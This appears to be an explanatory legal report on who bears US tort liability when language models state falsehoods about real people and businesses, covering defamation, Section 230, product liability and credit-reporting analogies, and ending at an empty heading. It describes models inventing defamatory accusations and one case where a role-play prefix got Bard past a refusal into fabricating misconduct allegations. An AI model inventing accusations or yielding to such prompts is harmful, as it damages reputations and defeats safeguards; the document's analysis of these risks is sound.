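# Who Is Responsible When an AI Model States Falsehoods: Data Suppliers, Developers or Deployers

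## How a false statement leaves a model, and the law that may apply

A language model is a computer program that produces text by estimating, word by word, what is likely to come next. Companies train these models on large collections of writing and offer them to the public as chatbots, search summaries and customer-service assistants. Some of the models' answers are false, and a false answer about a real person or business can cause the person to lose a job or the business to lose customers.

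Several parties contribute to any such answer. A data supplier is anyone whose text or records a model learns from or looks up, such as an author, a website, the compiler of a dataset, or the operator of a licensed database or live feed. The developer is the company that trains the model and sets its general behaviour. The deployer is the company that offers the model to users in its own product. One company can be both developer and deployer, as Google is when it puts summaries by its own models at the top of its search results. The user asks the question and decides whether to believe the reply.

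In the United States, the law on who pays is mostly tort law, the largely judge-made rules on when one party must compensate another for harm. Judges developed most of it in cases about newspapers, bookshops and truck makers, long before chatbots existed.

### From source text to answer

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by an international group of experts, divides the making of an AI system into stages. Different companies sometimes carry out different stages, and control then passes from one company to another.

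The process starts with text that journalists, reviewers, forum users and government press offices publish, mostly with no thought of language models. Developers gather this text from across the internet, remove duplicates and filter out some of the harmful material. Writers control what they write and developers control what goes into the collection, but the developers' control is coarse. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) points out that nobody can vet a collection of this size by hand, so developers rely on filters applied to the whole collection.

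The developer then pre-trains the model, running the text through it for weeks or months and adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts the next word well. The resulting base model is good at continuing text plausibly, but nothing in pre-training teaches it to hold back. If someone asks what Person A was accused of, a base model will tend to supply an accusation, because that is the most likely continuation. Henderson and colleagues report that ChatGPT 3.5 produced the false claim that a court had found their co-author Lemley liable for misappropriating trade secrets. The association may have come from Lemley's academic articles on trade secrets.

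Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Contractors write good answers to sample questions, other people rate the model's own answers, and the developer trains the model towards the highly rated ones. The developer can also use this stage to encourage the model to abstain, or decline to answer, when it is not confident enough.

Many systems also use retrieval, in which software searches for documents when a question arrives and adds them to the text the model uses to compose its answer. The developer or deployer who assembles the system chooses which sources to search. Retrieval helps, but according to Henderson and colleagues its record is mixed, because models still make unsupported statements even when given the right document, and an answer that faithfully follows an inaccurate page will also be inaccurate.

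The deployer then builds the model into a product, adding filters and standing instructions on tone, subject matter and how to handle awkward questions. The user normally does not see these instructions. OpenAI trains its models to follow a "chain of command" in which its own rules come first, then the instructions of companies that build on its models (which OpenAI calls "developers" and this report calls deployers), then the user's. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI also promises never to use standing instructions to compromise objectivity on purpose in its own products, such as ChatGPT. That promise does not cover instructions that other deployers write.

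Decoding settings also affect the text a model produces. At each step the model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and the decoding procedure picks one. A common setting, temperature (T), raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If three candidate words have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 78%, 20% and 2%, while a temperature of 2 changes them to about 47%, 33% and 19%. Another setting, top_p, removes the least likely words from the list. A low temperature produces the most likely wording almost every time, but that wording isn't necessarily true.

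Developers have been taking over these controls from deployers. In 2025 Anthropic let customers of its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model set either temperature or top_p. Its successor, Claude 5 Sonnet, ignores both, according to the *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, which resells access to models. A table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a user's post on OpenAI's forum, shows much the same for OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, though there are some exceptions. A deployer can hardly be held responsible for a setting it cannot change, so on these models the developer becomes responsible for decoding.

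Last, the wording of the user's question affects the answer. "Is this firm any good?" doesn't assume there is a lawsuit, but "What is the lawsuit against this firm about?" does, and the most likely continuation is a description of one.

### The roofing firm

Consider a small roofing firm. A homeowner who is thinking of hiring it asks a chatbot about it, and the answer states that the state attorney general is suing the firm over deceptive sales practices. No such suit is pending. The homeowner hires someone else. There are at least four ways this could have come about:

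- (a) A web page falsely reports the suit, and the answer passes the report on.
- (b) The page is accurate but concerns another firm with a similar name.
- (c) The page was accurate when it appeared. The attorney general did sue, the case ended two years ago, and nobody updated the page.
- (d) No page anywhere reports such a suit. The statement is an invented claim, which people often call a hallucination.

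In all four cases the homeowner reads the same sentence and the firm loses the same job, but different people could have prevented it. In (a), a careless author is at fault. In (b) and (c), the author did nothing wrong, and the mistake lies in matching a page to a firm or in ignoring its date. In (d), there is no author to blame. How much false output comes from the data and how much from training and decoding is disputed. Henderson and colleagues flatly deny that invented accusations are "a problem of bad inputs".

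Not all real disputes fit neatly into one variant, but Jeffery Battle's does. According to the law firm Haynes Boone, Battle, a technologist, sued Microsoft for $25 million in 2023 after its Bing search engine, using ChatGPT, confused him with Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist whose name differs from his only by two transposed letters.

The dispute closest to the roofing example is harder to classify. According to the complaint in Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025), employees of this Minnesota solar installer found a Google summary in September 2024 that said the state attorney general was suing the company for misleading customers and hiding fees. Google linked four sources. The attorney general's own announcement, from April 2022, named ten parties, none of them Wolf River. A radio station's article on the same suit did not mention the company either. The other two sources were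 a newspaper article on hidden solar fees and a customer review, and the complaint alleges that neither reported any suit against Wolf River. The summary attached a real lawsuit against other firms in the same trade and state to Wolf River, though the names were not similar. The claim was invented from true material, which puts it somewhere between (b) and (d).

The complaint also bears on the user's role. It alleges that Google's search box suggested "Wolf River Electric lawsuit" to anyone who began typing the company's name. A customer who clicked on it would have asked a leading question that Google had suggested. These are one side's allegations, but the complaint attaches printed summaries as exhibits, so at least their wording is easy to check.

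### Defamation

Defamation is the tort that protects reputation. American lawyers usually start from the Restatements, summaries of the common law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practitioners. Courts often follow them but do not have to. The version from 1977, as EFF's *Defamation*, a guide by the digital-rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, sets it out, requires four things:

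1. a false and defamatory statement about someone else;
2. publication of it, without a legal privilege, to a third party;
3. fault on the publisher's part, amounting at least to negligence;
4. either proof of special harm, which means financial loss, or a kind of statement for which the law does not demand that proof.

The statement must concern the plaintiff. In variant (b), the page made true statements about another firm, so the roofing firm has no claim against the page's author. The chatbot's answer does name the roofing firm, so any claim has to start with that answer.

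The statement must also be false in a way that matters. Courts disregard small inaccuracies and ask whether the statement would affect a reader differently from the truth. This makes variant (c) the hardest of the four for the firm. If the attorney general sued over fraud and the firm settled, "is being sued" and "was sued two years ago" may leave much the same impression. If the attorney general dropped the case for lack of evidence, "is being sued" leaves a much worse impression than the truth.

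CALI's *Introduction to Defamation's Elements at Common Law (Until 1964)*, a chapter of a free law-school casebook, explains that a statement is published if even one other person sees or hears it, because the tort protects a person's reputation and not their feelings. One homeowner reading the chatbot's reply is therefore enough, but there would be no claim if only the firm's owner had seen it. Publication also requires knowledge. Robert Post, one of the two professors drafting the next Restatement, explains in an interview for The ALI Adviser's *Project Spotlight* that nobody can publish a defamatory statement without actually knowing the content of what they transmit. Libraries and bookshops have therefore had their own rule, which makes them liable once someone tells them that a book is defamatory. No employee reads a chatbot's answer before the homeowner does, so much of the company's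 legal position depends on whether it is more like a newspaper or a bookshop. In 2026 the American Law Institute's members approved the opening chapter of the new text, *Torts*, which has separate sections on publication, distributors and fault.

The degree of fault a plaintiff must prove depends on who the plaintiff is. At common law, a speaker who had taken every care was still liable. The Supreme Court changed that on free-speech grounds in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), which required public officials to prove "actual malice". The requirement was later extended to public figures. Actual malice means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, regardless of any spite. Few plaintiffs can prove this. A private figure, which a small roofing firm almost certainly is, generally needs to show only negligence, meaning that a reasonable publisher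 would not have published the statement in the circumstances. It is less clear where to look for negligence when no human wrote the sentence. A review in Jotwell, a journal that discusses legal scholarship, describes law professor Eugene Volokh's proposal that the victim might prove carelessness in the design or operation of the program.

A chatbot that only passes on what a web page reported comes under an old rule of American law, the repetition rule. A person who repeats a libel is liable "as if he had originally published it", in the words of the Restatement, quoted in Media Law Resource Center's *The Neutral Reportage Doctrine*. Naming the source does not help. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Is Accurately Repeating a Defamatory Allegation Itself Defamatory?* cites a 1985 Rhode Island decision about a newspaper that had reported a rumour that a developer was guilty of arson. The court held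 that the report could be defamatory even though the paper had written that some residents were stretching the facts. The Google summary about Wolf River began "According to recent news reports", which is no defence under the repetition rule, even where such reports exist.

The rule removes one excuse but not others. Fault still matters, so a company that reasonably believed the page in variant (a) has not been negligent towards a private firm. A privilege also protects fair and substantially accurate reports of official proceedings, even when the allegations made in those proceedings are untrue. It would cover the original article in variant (c), and perhaps an answer that repeated the article with the right dates. It does not apply in (b) or (d), because the attorney general never brought proceedings against the roofing firm.

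The largest exception is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal statute that bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. The Volokh Conspiracy describes two decisions that applied it to people who had deliberately passed on others' accusations, one in an email newsletter and one by forwarding an email. Section 230 therefore prevents the repetition rule from applying to most ordinary online reposting. Whether a sentence composed by a model counts as information from somebody else is a harder question, and variant (a) gives a company its best chance of arguing that it does.

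### Negligence and negligent misrepresentation

Negligence in general is a failure to take reasonable care that harms someone to whom the careless party owed a duty. Courts readily allow claims for bodily injury and property damage, but they are reluctant to allow claims for purely financial loss because they worry about claims without limit. They also tend to send plaintiffs whose real complaint is a damaged reputation to defamation law, which has stricter conditions. The roofing firm would therefore gain little from a negligence claim.

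Negligent misrepresentation does cover financial loss. The Restatement version compensates people who justifiably relied on false information that someone, in the course of business, carelessly supplied to guide others in their transactions. The roofing firm could not use it, because the firm did not rely on the false answer. The homeowner did rely on it, and if the replacement roofer charged $4,000 more for the same work, the homeowner could at least frame a claim for the difference. The main dispute would be whether relying on a chatbot was justified, especially if the screen warned about mistakes. Such claims suit a customer who acts on a wrong price, policy or deadline much better than they suit the person a false answer is about.

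### Product liability

Product liability makes commercial sellers answer for defective goods. The classic statement is section 402A of the 1965 Restatement, and CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, another chapter of the casebook, reprints it. The seller is liable even after taking "all possible care", and even to people who never bought anything from it. The Restatement of 1998 sorts defects into three kinds:

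- A manufacturing defect is a departure of the product from its intended design, whatever care the maker took.
- A design defect is a foreseeable danger in the design itself that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced, where leaving out the alternative makes the product not reasonably safe.
- A failure to warn is a foreseeable danger that reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced, again where their absence makes the product not reasonably safe.

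A Texas case shows why it matters whether a defect is in a product's manufacturing or its design. Tiburicio Ledesma's new Ford pickup lurched out of control and hit two parked cars, and the rear axle assembly came apart. Ledesma said a defective part caused the accident, while Ford said the accident broke the assembly. A jury awarded Ledesma $215,380, but in 2007 the Texas Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the trial judge had not asked the jury whether the truck departed from Ford's specifications. The court reasoned that jurors might have held Ford liable for a flaw in the design, which requires proof of a safer alternative. A chatbot has no specification for its individual sentences, so lawyers disagree about whether a false answer departs from the design or results from it.

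The roofing firm faces an earlier obstacle, which is the kind of harm it suffered. Section 402A covers "physical harm" to users, consumers and their property, and the 1998 text covers "harm to persons or property". Lost income counts under the 1998 text when it follows from an injury or from damage to property, as when a crash keeps a driver off work. The firm lost jobs because of what a homeowner believed, without any injury or property damage.

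The Constitution adds a second difficulty. Strict product liability does not require proof of fault, but since *Sullivan* and the decisions after it, a plaintiff who sues over damage to reputation nearly always has to prove some. Courts have good reason not to let the roofing firm relabel its libel claim as a product defect claim, because that would bring back the strict liability that the Supreme Court took away.

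Bodily injury is different. Henderson and colleagues found that a Google search on what to do when someone is having a seizure returned a website's list of things not to do. Google's software had copied the list accurately but left out the "not", so anyone who followed the advice could have hurt the patient. Suppose the homeowner asks the chatbot whether an old fibre-cement roof will bear a person's weight, gets a confident yes and falls through it. A broken leg is harm to a person under either Restatement, the danger is foreseeable, and it is easy to describe a safer design, one that declines such questions or tells people to keep off the roof. The homeowner would still have to persuade a court that an answer is a product.

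## The view that the fault lies in the data

In variant (a) of the roofing example, the chatbot repeated someone else's false report of a lawsuit. When the firm complains, the company behind the chatbot can reply that the complaint belongs with whoever wrote the page. This bad-inputs defence blames a false answer on false or misleading source material, and so clears the people who built or offered the model.

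This reply has merit, though it may not seem so to a roofer who has just lost a job. A librarian who fetches a newspaper has not made the accusations printed in it, and neither has a search engine that lists the newspaper's website. Whoever wrote the page chose to accuse the firm and could have checked with one call to the attorney general's office. The developer had an enormous number of pages to process and no reason to check this one closely. Making companies pay whenever they repeated a false accusation from the web would also harm the public. The easiest precaution would be to repeat no accusations, and homeowners would stop hearing about the roofers whom the attorney general really is suing.

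All of this depends on someone having written the falsehood, which no one did in variant (d). When there is such an author, American law has accepted the argument for thirty years, at least for services that carry other people's words.

### Section 230

Section 230 protects online services from liability for "information provided by another information content provider", a term it defines as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. Under this rule, which follows the reasoning of the bad-inputs defence, the author of a defamatory post is liable, but the service that carried it is not.

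Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects an online service more than the common law protects a library, because the service keeps its protection even after someone complains. In *Zeran v. AOL* (1997), an anonymous user posted advertisements for T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing and gave Kenneth Zeran's telephone number. Zeran told AOL, but the posts and the threatening calls continued. A federal appeals court still ruled for AOL, reasoning that liability after notice would push services to delete whatever anyone complained about.

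The phrase "in whole or in part" is where the protection runs out, because a service can help to develop what its users write. The leading case is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), about a website that matched people with spare rooms. The site made subscribers state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and it used the answers to decide which listings to show them. It also had an empty box for further comments. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Section 230 protected the site for what people typed in the box but not for the compulsory questions. A service loses its protection when it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. Ordinary editing doesn't count. Taking the word "not" out of a message that someone did *not* steal a painting does. (Losing the protection is not the same as losing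 the case. Four years later the same court decided that the housing laws did not reach the choice of a roommate, and the site won.)

Courts in other parts of the country have adopted the material contribution test, and it separates the roofing variants fairly well.

Variant (a) is easy if the chatbot quotes the page, because the author made the accusation and the software only repeated it. But chatbots mostly write new sentences, and then the outcome depends on what "information" means in the statute. If it means the accusation, the author provided it and the company is protected. If it means the sentence, the company's own software produced it, and nothing a model writes could qualify for protection. The material contribution test favours the first reading, since rewording an accusation does not make it more defamatory. The test no longer helps the company if the software makes the accusation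 stronger, for instance by presenting a rumoured lawsuit as a real one. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, raises the same difficulty about the social network X, where users ask the chatbot Grok whether other people's posts are true. The posts are plainly third-party speech, but the status of Grok's replies is less clear.

In variant (b) the page truthfully names another firm. The answer is defamatory only because it switches the names, and the page's author had no part in that. This is much closer to the deleted "not" than to a search result, so the defence should fail. It should also fail in Wolf River Electric's case, on the facts in its complaint, because the lawsuit was real but the defendants were other firms. The law firm Quinn Emanuel lists mixing true facts into a false claim as a common pattern in these disputes.

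Variant (c) could be decided either way. An answer that shows a two-year-old article with its date adds nothing to the article, but one that turns "the attorney general filed suit in March two years ago" into "the attorney general is suing" changes the facts. An intermediate case is an undated page that still says "is suing" because nobody took it down. A company that repeats that page word for word has a reasonable claim to protection.

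Variant (d) has no other provider. Baughman (2026), in *Defamation by chatbot*, expects companies to argue that a model merely "remixes" its training text, so the information still comes from others. Baughman replies, drawing partly on Volokh, that people also speak by rearranging words they have met before, and nobody thinks this excuses libel. This is a good answer, since someone who cuts letters out of newspapers to make a threatening note cannot blame the newspapers. Baughman adds that the victim of an ordinary online libel can at least in theory sue the human author, whereas protection for invented claims would leave the victim with nobody to sue. Baughman is not neutral, being a lawyer for Robby Starbuck, an activist who is suing Google over what its chatbots produced. But the point about authors still matters, because the defence is persuasive only if the victim can sue someone else.

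### What courts have done with it

No court had explicitly extended Section 230 to a generative model's output when Baughman wrote in February 2026. *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), an August survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, still treats the question as undecided. The nearest rulings come from the federal trial court in northern California. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), the court let X keep its protection even though it used generative AI to moderate posts. In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024) and *Bouck v. Meta* (2026), which concerned tools that enhance or revise advertisements, the court treated Meta's contribution as a question of fact. These rulings roughly fit the material contribution test, since rewriting an advertisement may add to its content but removing a post does not.

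The Third Circuit went further in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). TikTok's algorithm had recommended a "Blackout Challenge" video to a child, and the court held that Section 230 did not protect that recommendation, even though a user had made the video. By that reasoning, protection is in doubt even in variant (a), because the company's software chose which accusation to show.

A remark by Justice Neil Gorsuch at a Supreme Court hearing is often cited against the AI companies. GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI* reports that he described AI-written poetry and polemics as content that "goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content". The remark counts against variant (d), but faithfully summarizing a page is arguably digesting it, and a judge's remark at a hearing is not binding. Congress hasn't settled the matter either. Fortune (2025) reported that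 Senator Ted Cruz's objection blocked a bill by Senator Josh Hawley to make clear that AI companies have no immunity for what their systems generate.

Google's conduct is also some evidence. The Delaware Superior Court's opinion in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026) sets out Google's three arguments for dismissing the suit, which concern damages, publication and actual malice. Section 230 is not among them. Google may have given up little by leaving it out, because Starbuck alleges pure invention, including made-up sources, which is variant (d). The omission doesn't show what Google would argue if the case involved a false page that really existed. In Germany, which has no Section 230, Google did argue that the content of its summaries was not its own, and a Munich court disagreed, according to ASIS International (2026).

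A company with a good Section 230 argument may still have to fight a long case. Meta, facing thousands of suits over the design of its social networks, tried to appeal when a trial judge let some of the claims proceed. The Ninth Circuit dismissed the appeal in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), holding that Section 230 gives a defence to liability, not immunity from suit. Meta must therefore wait for a final judgment before it can appeal. The judges added that the Section 230 question could not be separated from the facts alleged in the complaint. EFF objects that the panel ignored *Roommates.com*, in which the full court wrote that the law should spare websites "costly and protracted legal battles" as well as liability.

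The practical effect for AI companies could be large. Whether an accusation came from a page or from the model is a factual question, and the developer holds the training text and the records of what its software fetched. A roofing firm can hardly prove that a claim appears nowhere on the internet, but if its case reaches the stage at which each side must hand over documents, it can use the developer's documents instead.

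Plaintiffs can also try to avoid Section 230 altogether. Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026) explains that courts in the social media cases have distinguished claims that treat a platform as the publisher of its users' posts, which Section 230 bars, from claims about the platform's own design or failure to warn. The roofing firm might argue that it is suing over a system that repeats accusations without checking them, rather than over the false page. A court could well see that as the same libel claim reworded.

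### Suing the author or the data company

If the fault lies in the data, the firm should be able to collect damages from whoever supplied it. In variant (a) it can try, because whoever wrote a false accusation is liable to the firm. Under the 1977 Restatement, that person is also liable for harm from repetition that could reasonably be expected, and each year it becomes more reasonable to expect chatbots to repeat what is on the web.

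In practice the author may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay damages. States also commonly allow only one to three years for a libel suit, and most count from the day the page was first posted, however many people read it later. If a chatbot repeats a five-year-old post, the time to sue its author may have run out before the firm hears of the accusation.

Companies that compile data from authors and sell it to developers might hope to use Section 230 themselves. A ruling on LiveRamp, which runs a marketplace for dossiers on individuals, suggests that they can't always do so. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the court held LiveRamp to be an information content provider because it was at least partly responsible for creating the dossiers. Goldman, a law professor, dislikes the court's further statement that a company loses protection by "shaping"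 content, which could describe almost any service. The narrower point about creating dossiers seems sound, because a dossier is something new even if every line in it came from elsewhere.

### Data as a component

Under section 5 of the 1998 Restatement on product liability, the seller of a component used in someone else's product is liable in two situations for harm from the finished product. In the first, the component itself was defective and the defect caused the harm. In the second, the seller substantially took part in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

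The rule on raw materials protects sellers of sound materials from liability for other companies' bad designs. DuPont sold Teflon to a company called Vitek, which put it into jaw implants that broke down in patients' bodies. Patients sued DuPont, and federal appeals courts ruled for the company because the Teflon itself was not defective. The Restatement's commentary makes the same point about sand, gravel and kerosene. A basic raw material can be contaminated, but it can't be badly designed, and a manufacturer that picks the wrong material for a product is at fault for that choice.

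Most text on the web is raw material in this sense, including the articles in variants (b) and (c). If a system produces a false answer from them, their authors are in the same position as DuPont. Variant (a) looks more like contamination, but the rule requires a supplier to be "in the business" of distributing components, and someone who writes a blog post is hardly in the business of distributing components for language models.

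A licensed database is different because its vendor may help build the product. Suppose a vendor of court records sends engineers to help build a chatbot's search, and they set it to match companies on name alone. The chatbot then attributes another firm's lawsuit to a roofing firm, even though the records are accurate. That is substantial participation, and the vendor would have a hard time blaming the developer for a choice its own staff made.

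Like the rest of the 1998 text, the rule does not cover the roofing firm's lost jobs, but it might help the homeowner on the fibre-cement roof. If the vendor sells a table of roofing materials, one row wrongly marks a brittle sheet as safe to walk on, and the chatbot repeats the row, then the component itself is defective and the homeowner has a broken leg. The remaining question is whether a table of facts is a product. The European Union's new product liability directive can treat a live data feed as a component. American courts have had to work from much older cases. The AI LEAD Act, a bill in Congress, would classify some AI systems as products, but Arnold & Porter describes it as aimed at developers and deployers.

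### Charts and mushrooms

The best American authority for treating wrong information as a defective product comes from aviation. The publisher Jeppesen sold charts that pilots used to approach airports on instruments. After several crashes, courts held in four decisions between 1981 and 1985 that such charts were products.

The charts were wrong in different ways. The first decision followed a crash on the approach to Las Vegas that killed everyone on board a Bonanza Airlines plane. According to Quimbee's case summary, *Aetna Casualty & Surety Co. v. Jeppesen & Co*, the airline's insurer paid the families' claims and then sued Jeppesen. The figures on the chart were correct, but its two drawings appeared to share a scale when one covered fifteen miles and the other three. The California Court of Appeal's *Fluor Corp. v. Jeppesen & Co* (1985) concerned a business jet that crashed near Saranac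 Lake, New York, on a snowy night in December 1972. The chart left out the highest land around the airport, contrary to Jeppesen's own standards. The trial judge had refused to let the jury consider strict liability, reasoning that a sheet of paper is not dangerous in itself. The appeal judges held that this was a mistake.

*Brocklesby v. United States* (1985) bears most directly on the bad-inputs defence. A cargo plane hit a mountain in Alaska, killing its crew, because of a fault in a landing procedure written by the federal government. Jeppesen, which sold a chart of the procedure, argued that it had only republished the government's text. The Ninth Circuit still upheld its liability, because Jeppesen had turned the text into its own graphic and sold it as containing everything a pilot needed. The case matches variant (a), except that the government takes the place of the website, the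 chart takes the place of the chatbot's answer, and the harm was physical injury rather than lost trade.

Six years later, in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit refused to go any further. Two mushroom enthusiasts had relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide what was safe to eat, and both needed liver transplants. They sued Putnam, the American publisher, which had bought finished copies from a British publisher and had neither written nor edited the book. The judges distinguished the book's paper and print, which may be a product, from its ideas, which are not. They worried that authors facing liability without fault would stop writing. They also rejected a special rule for how-to books on dangerous activities, because they saw no clear line between those and other books that tell people what to do.

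The plaintiffs compared the mushroom guide to the charts. The judges replied that a chart is a technical tool, most like a compass, while the guide was like a book on how to use a compass. They added that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might be in the same category as a compass.

The court also rejected the negligence claim, because a publisher has no duty to check the accuracy of the books it publishes. The publisher also did not have to print a warning, since it could not know what to warn about without checking the book. The opinion lists other cases with similar results, including suits by investors who had relied on wrong information from Standard & Poor's and *The Wall Street Journal*.

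The distinction between charts and books is not entirely clear, since a guide to telling edible mushrooms from deadly ones is highly technical and people use it much as pilots use charts. Still, it is a sensible way to classify data suppliers. News articles, reviews and forum posts are like the mushroom guide, and their authors have similar free-speech interests. A machine-readable table of load limits that no human reads for its ideas is more like a chart. The compiler of a web dataset resembles Putnam, having gathered other people's text without writing or editing it.

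Even when courts treat information as a product, as they have with aeronautical charts, the supplier is strictly liable only for physical injury and property damage. In the Ninth Circuit's *Sinai v. Books*, a plaintiff who claimed that car repair manuals were defective products lost because the only harm was financial, and California does not allow strict liability for purely financial harm.

### Credit reporting

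The American credit reporting industry has dealt for decades with false statements assembled from other people's data. Banks and other lenders send payment records to credit bureaus, which compile them into reports that lenders, landlords and employers buy. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, as later amended, imposes duties on both the bureaus and the lenders that supply the records.

Under the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, a business that furnishes data to a credit bureau may not report anything it knows, or has reasonable cause to believe, is inaccurate. The bureau must follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy" in its reports. When a consumer disputes an entry, the bureau must investigate, usually within 30 days, and pass the dispute to the furnisher, which must also investigate. The bureau must delete whatever it cannot verify. Only public authorities can enforce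 the ban on furnishing inaccurate data, but consumers can sue a furnisher that ignores a dispute forwarded by the bureau, and they can sue the bureau for careless procedures. In exchange, the Act blocks most libel and negligence suits over the reports unless there was malice or an intent to injure.

The roofing variants fit this scheme fairly well. A lender that reports a debt nobody owes is variant (a), and the lender bears the main burden of correcting the error once it hears of the dispute. The bureau isn't automatically liable for believing the lender, but it can't simply blame the lender either, because its own procedures must be reasonable. Variant (c) has a fixed answer, since bureaus must drop most negative information after seven years and bankruptcies after ten.

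The Supreme Court case *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) is an example of variant (b). The credit bureau TransUnion compared only customers' first and last names with a Treasury Department list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. In 2011 a car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because his report showed a match. The Treasury's list was accurate, Ramirez was not on it, and nobody seriously suggested that the Treasury should pay. A jury found that TransUnion had not used reasonable procedures. The Supreme Court held that 1,853 people whose reports had gone to businesses could sue over the false alerts, while 6,332 whose reports had stayed in TransUnion's files could not.

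The Act has no counterpart to variant (d), because it assumes that every entry has a furnisher who can recheck the account, and an invented claim has no account behind it. A developer that received a dispute over one would have nobody to forward it to. The Act also protects individuals and not companies, so a roofing firm could not use it even if a chatbot's operator counted as a credit bureau, which is doubtful for general-purpose products. The Act is useful instead as a pattern for dividing responsibility. Congress gave each party the duty it could carry out, and the furnisher's most enforceable duty begins when it is notified of a particular error, so lenders do not have to predict every mistake.

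### Scraped authors and paid suppliers

Lenders deal with credit bureaus regularly and know what the data is for. Paid data suppliers are in much the same position, but most of the people whose text trains a language model are not. When a developer scrapes a page, meaning copies it automatically from the web, the journalist or forum user who wrote it has not signed or promised anything, or received anything in return. The developer chose to take unchecked text at no charge, and it is hard to see why the risk in that choice should pass to someone who never learned of it.

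A developer might require a paid supplier to promise that court records match the official docket, or that corrections arrive within two days. Such a promise is a warranty, and if the supplier breaks it, the developer can sue without proving carelessness. Even in *Winter*, the judges noted that a publisher may take on the burden of accuracy. They contrasted Putnam with *Good Housekeeping* magazine, which a California court had held could be liable after it examined a product and gave it a seal of guarantee.

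Data licences often offer the records "as is" or cap damages at the fee. Suppose a feed wrongly lists a roofing firm as a defendant, and the developer settles with the firm for $300,000. If the licence costs $40,000 a year and caps damages at one year's fee, the developer recovers $40,000 and bears the other $260,000, although the mistake was entirely the supplier's. The roofing firm usually can't enforce any warranty in the licence because it isn't a party to it. The licence therefore determines how the companies share the loss, but has little effect on whether the victim gets paid.

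Suppliers also object that they can't foresee every use of their data. A weather service doesn't know that a chatbot's customer will consult its forecast before climbing onto a roof. This seems to me an unanswerable defence of the authors in (b) and (c), and the component rule already reflects it. The defence is much weaker where the data is false. A table that marks a brittle sheet as safe to walk on is wrong for every purpose, so it doesn't help the supplier to say that it didn't foresee a particular use. Anyone who plants false pages about a competitor in the hope that chatbots will pick them up has foreseen the use.

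Data that is true but unsuitable is a harder case, and much depends on what the supplier disclosed. If a vendor tells the developer that its court records are a year out of date, and the developer still uses them to answer questions about current lawsuits, the developer is responsible for the outdated answer in variant (c). If the vendor sold the same records as a live feed, it can't reasonably claim that it couldn't foresee someone relying on them.

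## The view that the developer answers for what its model says

A developer that knowingly relies on outdated records is easy to blame. Several American law professors would also hold developers responsible for claims their models invent, even when no supplier gave them a bad record. They base this on what developers control, what prevention costs, and who can find out what went wrong.

### Control

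The developer decides which text goes into training and in what proportions, which answers to reward in post-training, how readily the model abstains, and which tests it must pass before release. A deployer can add instructions and filters, but it receives the model with those choices already built in.

GPT-3.5 made a false trade-secrets claim about Lemley. Henderson and colleagues found that its successor, GPT-4, did not repeat it. The accusation stopped because OpenAI changed the model, not because of anything a deployer did, which is a small demonstration of the developer's control over what its model says.

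Developers also choose which dangers to look for. The Volokh Conspiracy's *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, part of a draft article by Eugene Volokh, examines the 100-page report that OpenAI published with GPT-4 in 2023. The report covers self-harm advice, hateful content and help with planning attacks, but it never mentions libel, defamation or reputation. Volokh argues that a company able to suppress offensive text, much of it lawful, might be unreasonable to ignore text the law has long treated as harmful. By late 2024 ChatGPT refused requests meant to defame someone, but such refusals don't prevent false statements about a roofer when a homeowner asks an innocent question.

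The developer's control is far from complete, though. Henderson and colleagues found that Google's Bard declined to answer when asked what Peter Henderson was accused of. When they began the question with "Be a great private investigator", Bard produced detailed allegations of academic misconduct, with invented quotations. Remedies can also interfere with each other, since post-training on human ratings tends to make a model's confidence a poorer guide to its accuracy. None of this refutes the argument from control. A truck maker can't prevent every broken axle either, and negligence law requires only that it take reasonable care.

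### Prevention at least cost

Guido Calabresi, a law professor and later a federal judge, argued that the loss from an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. For language models, that will often be the developer, because a single improvement to the model reaches every product built on it.

Under Judge Learned Hand's formula for negligence, from a 1947 case about a runaway barge, a party is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose 2,000 businesses build on one model, which causes 40 false accusations a year at a loss of $50,000 each, or $2 million in all, and a filter would prevent them. If each business had to build its own filter for $3,000, the total cost would be $6 million, and no business would be careless to go without one, since its share of the expected loss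 is only $1,000. If the developer could add the filter once for $1 million, it would be careless not to.

These numbers are invented, and real checks also add a cost to every answer. Henderson and colleagues warned in 2023 that having a model revise its answers over several rounds could be slow and uneconomical. Volokh suggested a cheaper method, in which an answer is rechecked only when software detects that it probably accuses someone of misconduct. He had asked ChatGPT for American law professors with criminal convictions, and one entry reported a plagiarism allegation against a real professor. ChatGPT withdrew the allegation when he asked for more detail. If one answer in 200 triggered a recheck that doubled its cost, the total cost would rise by 0.5 per cent.

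### Information

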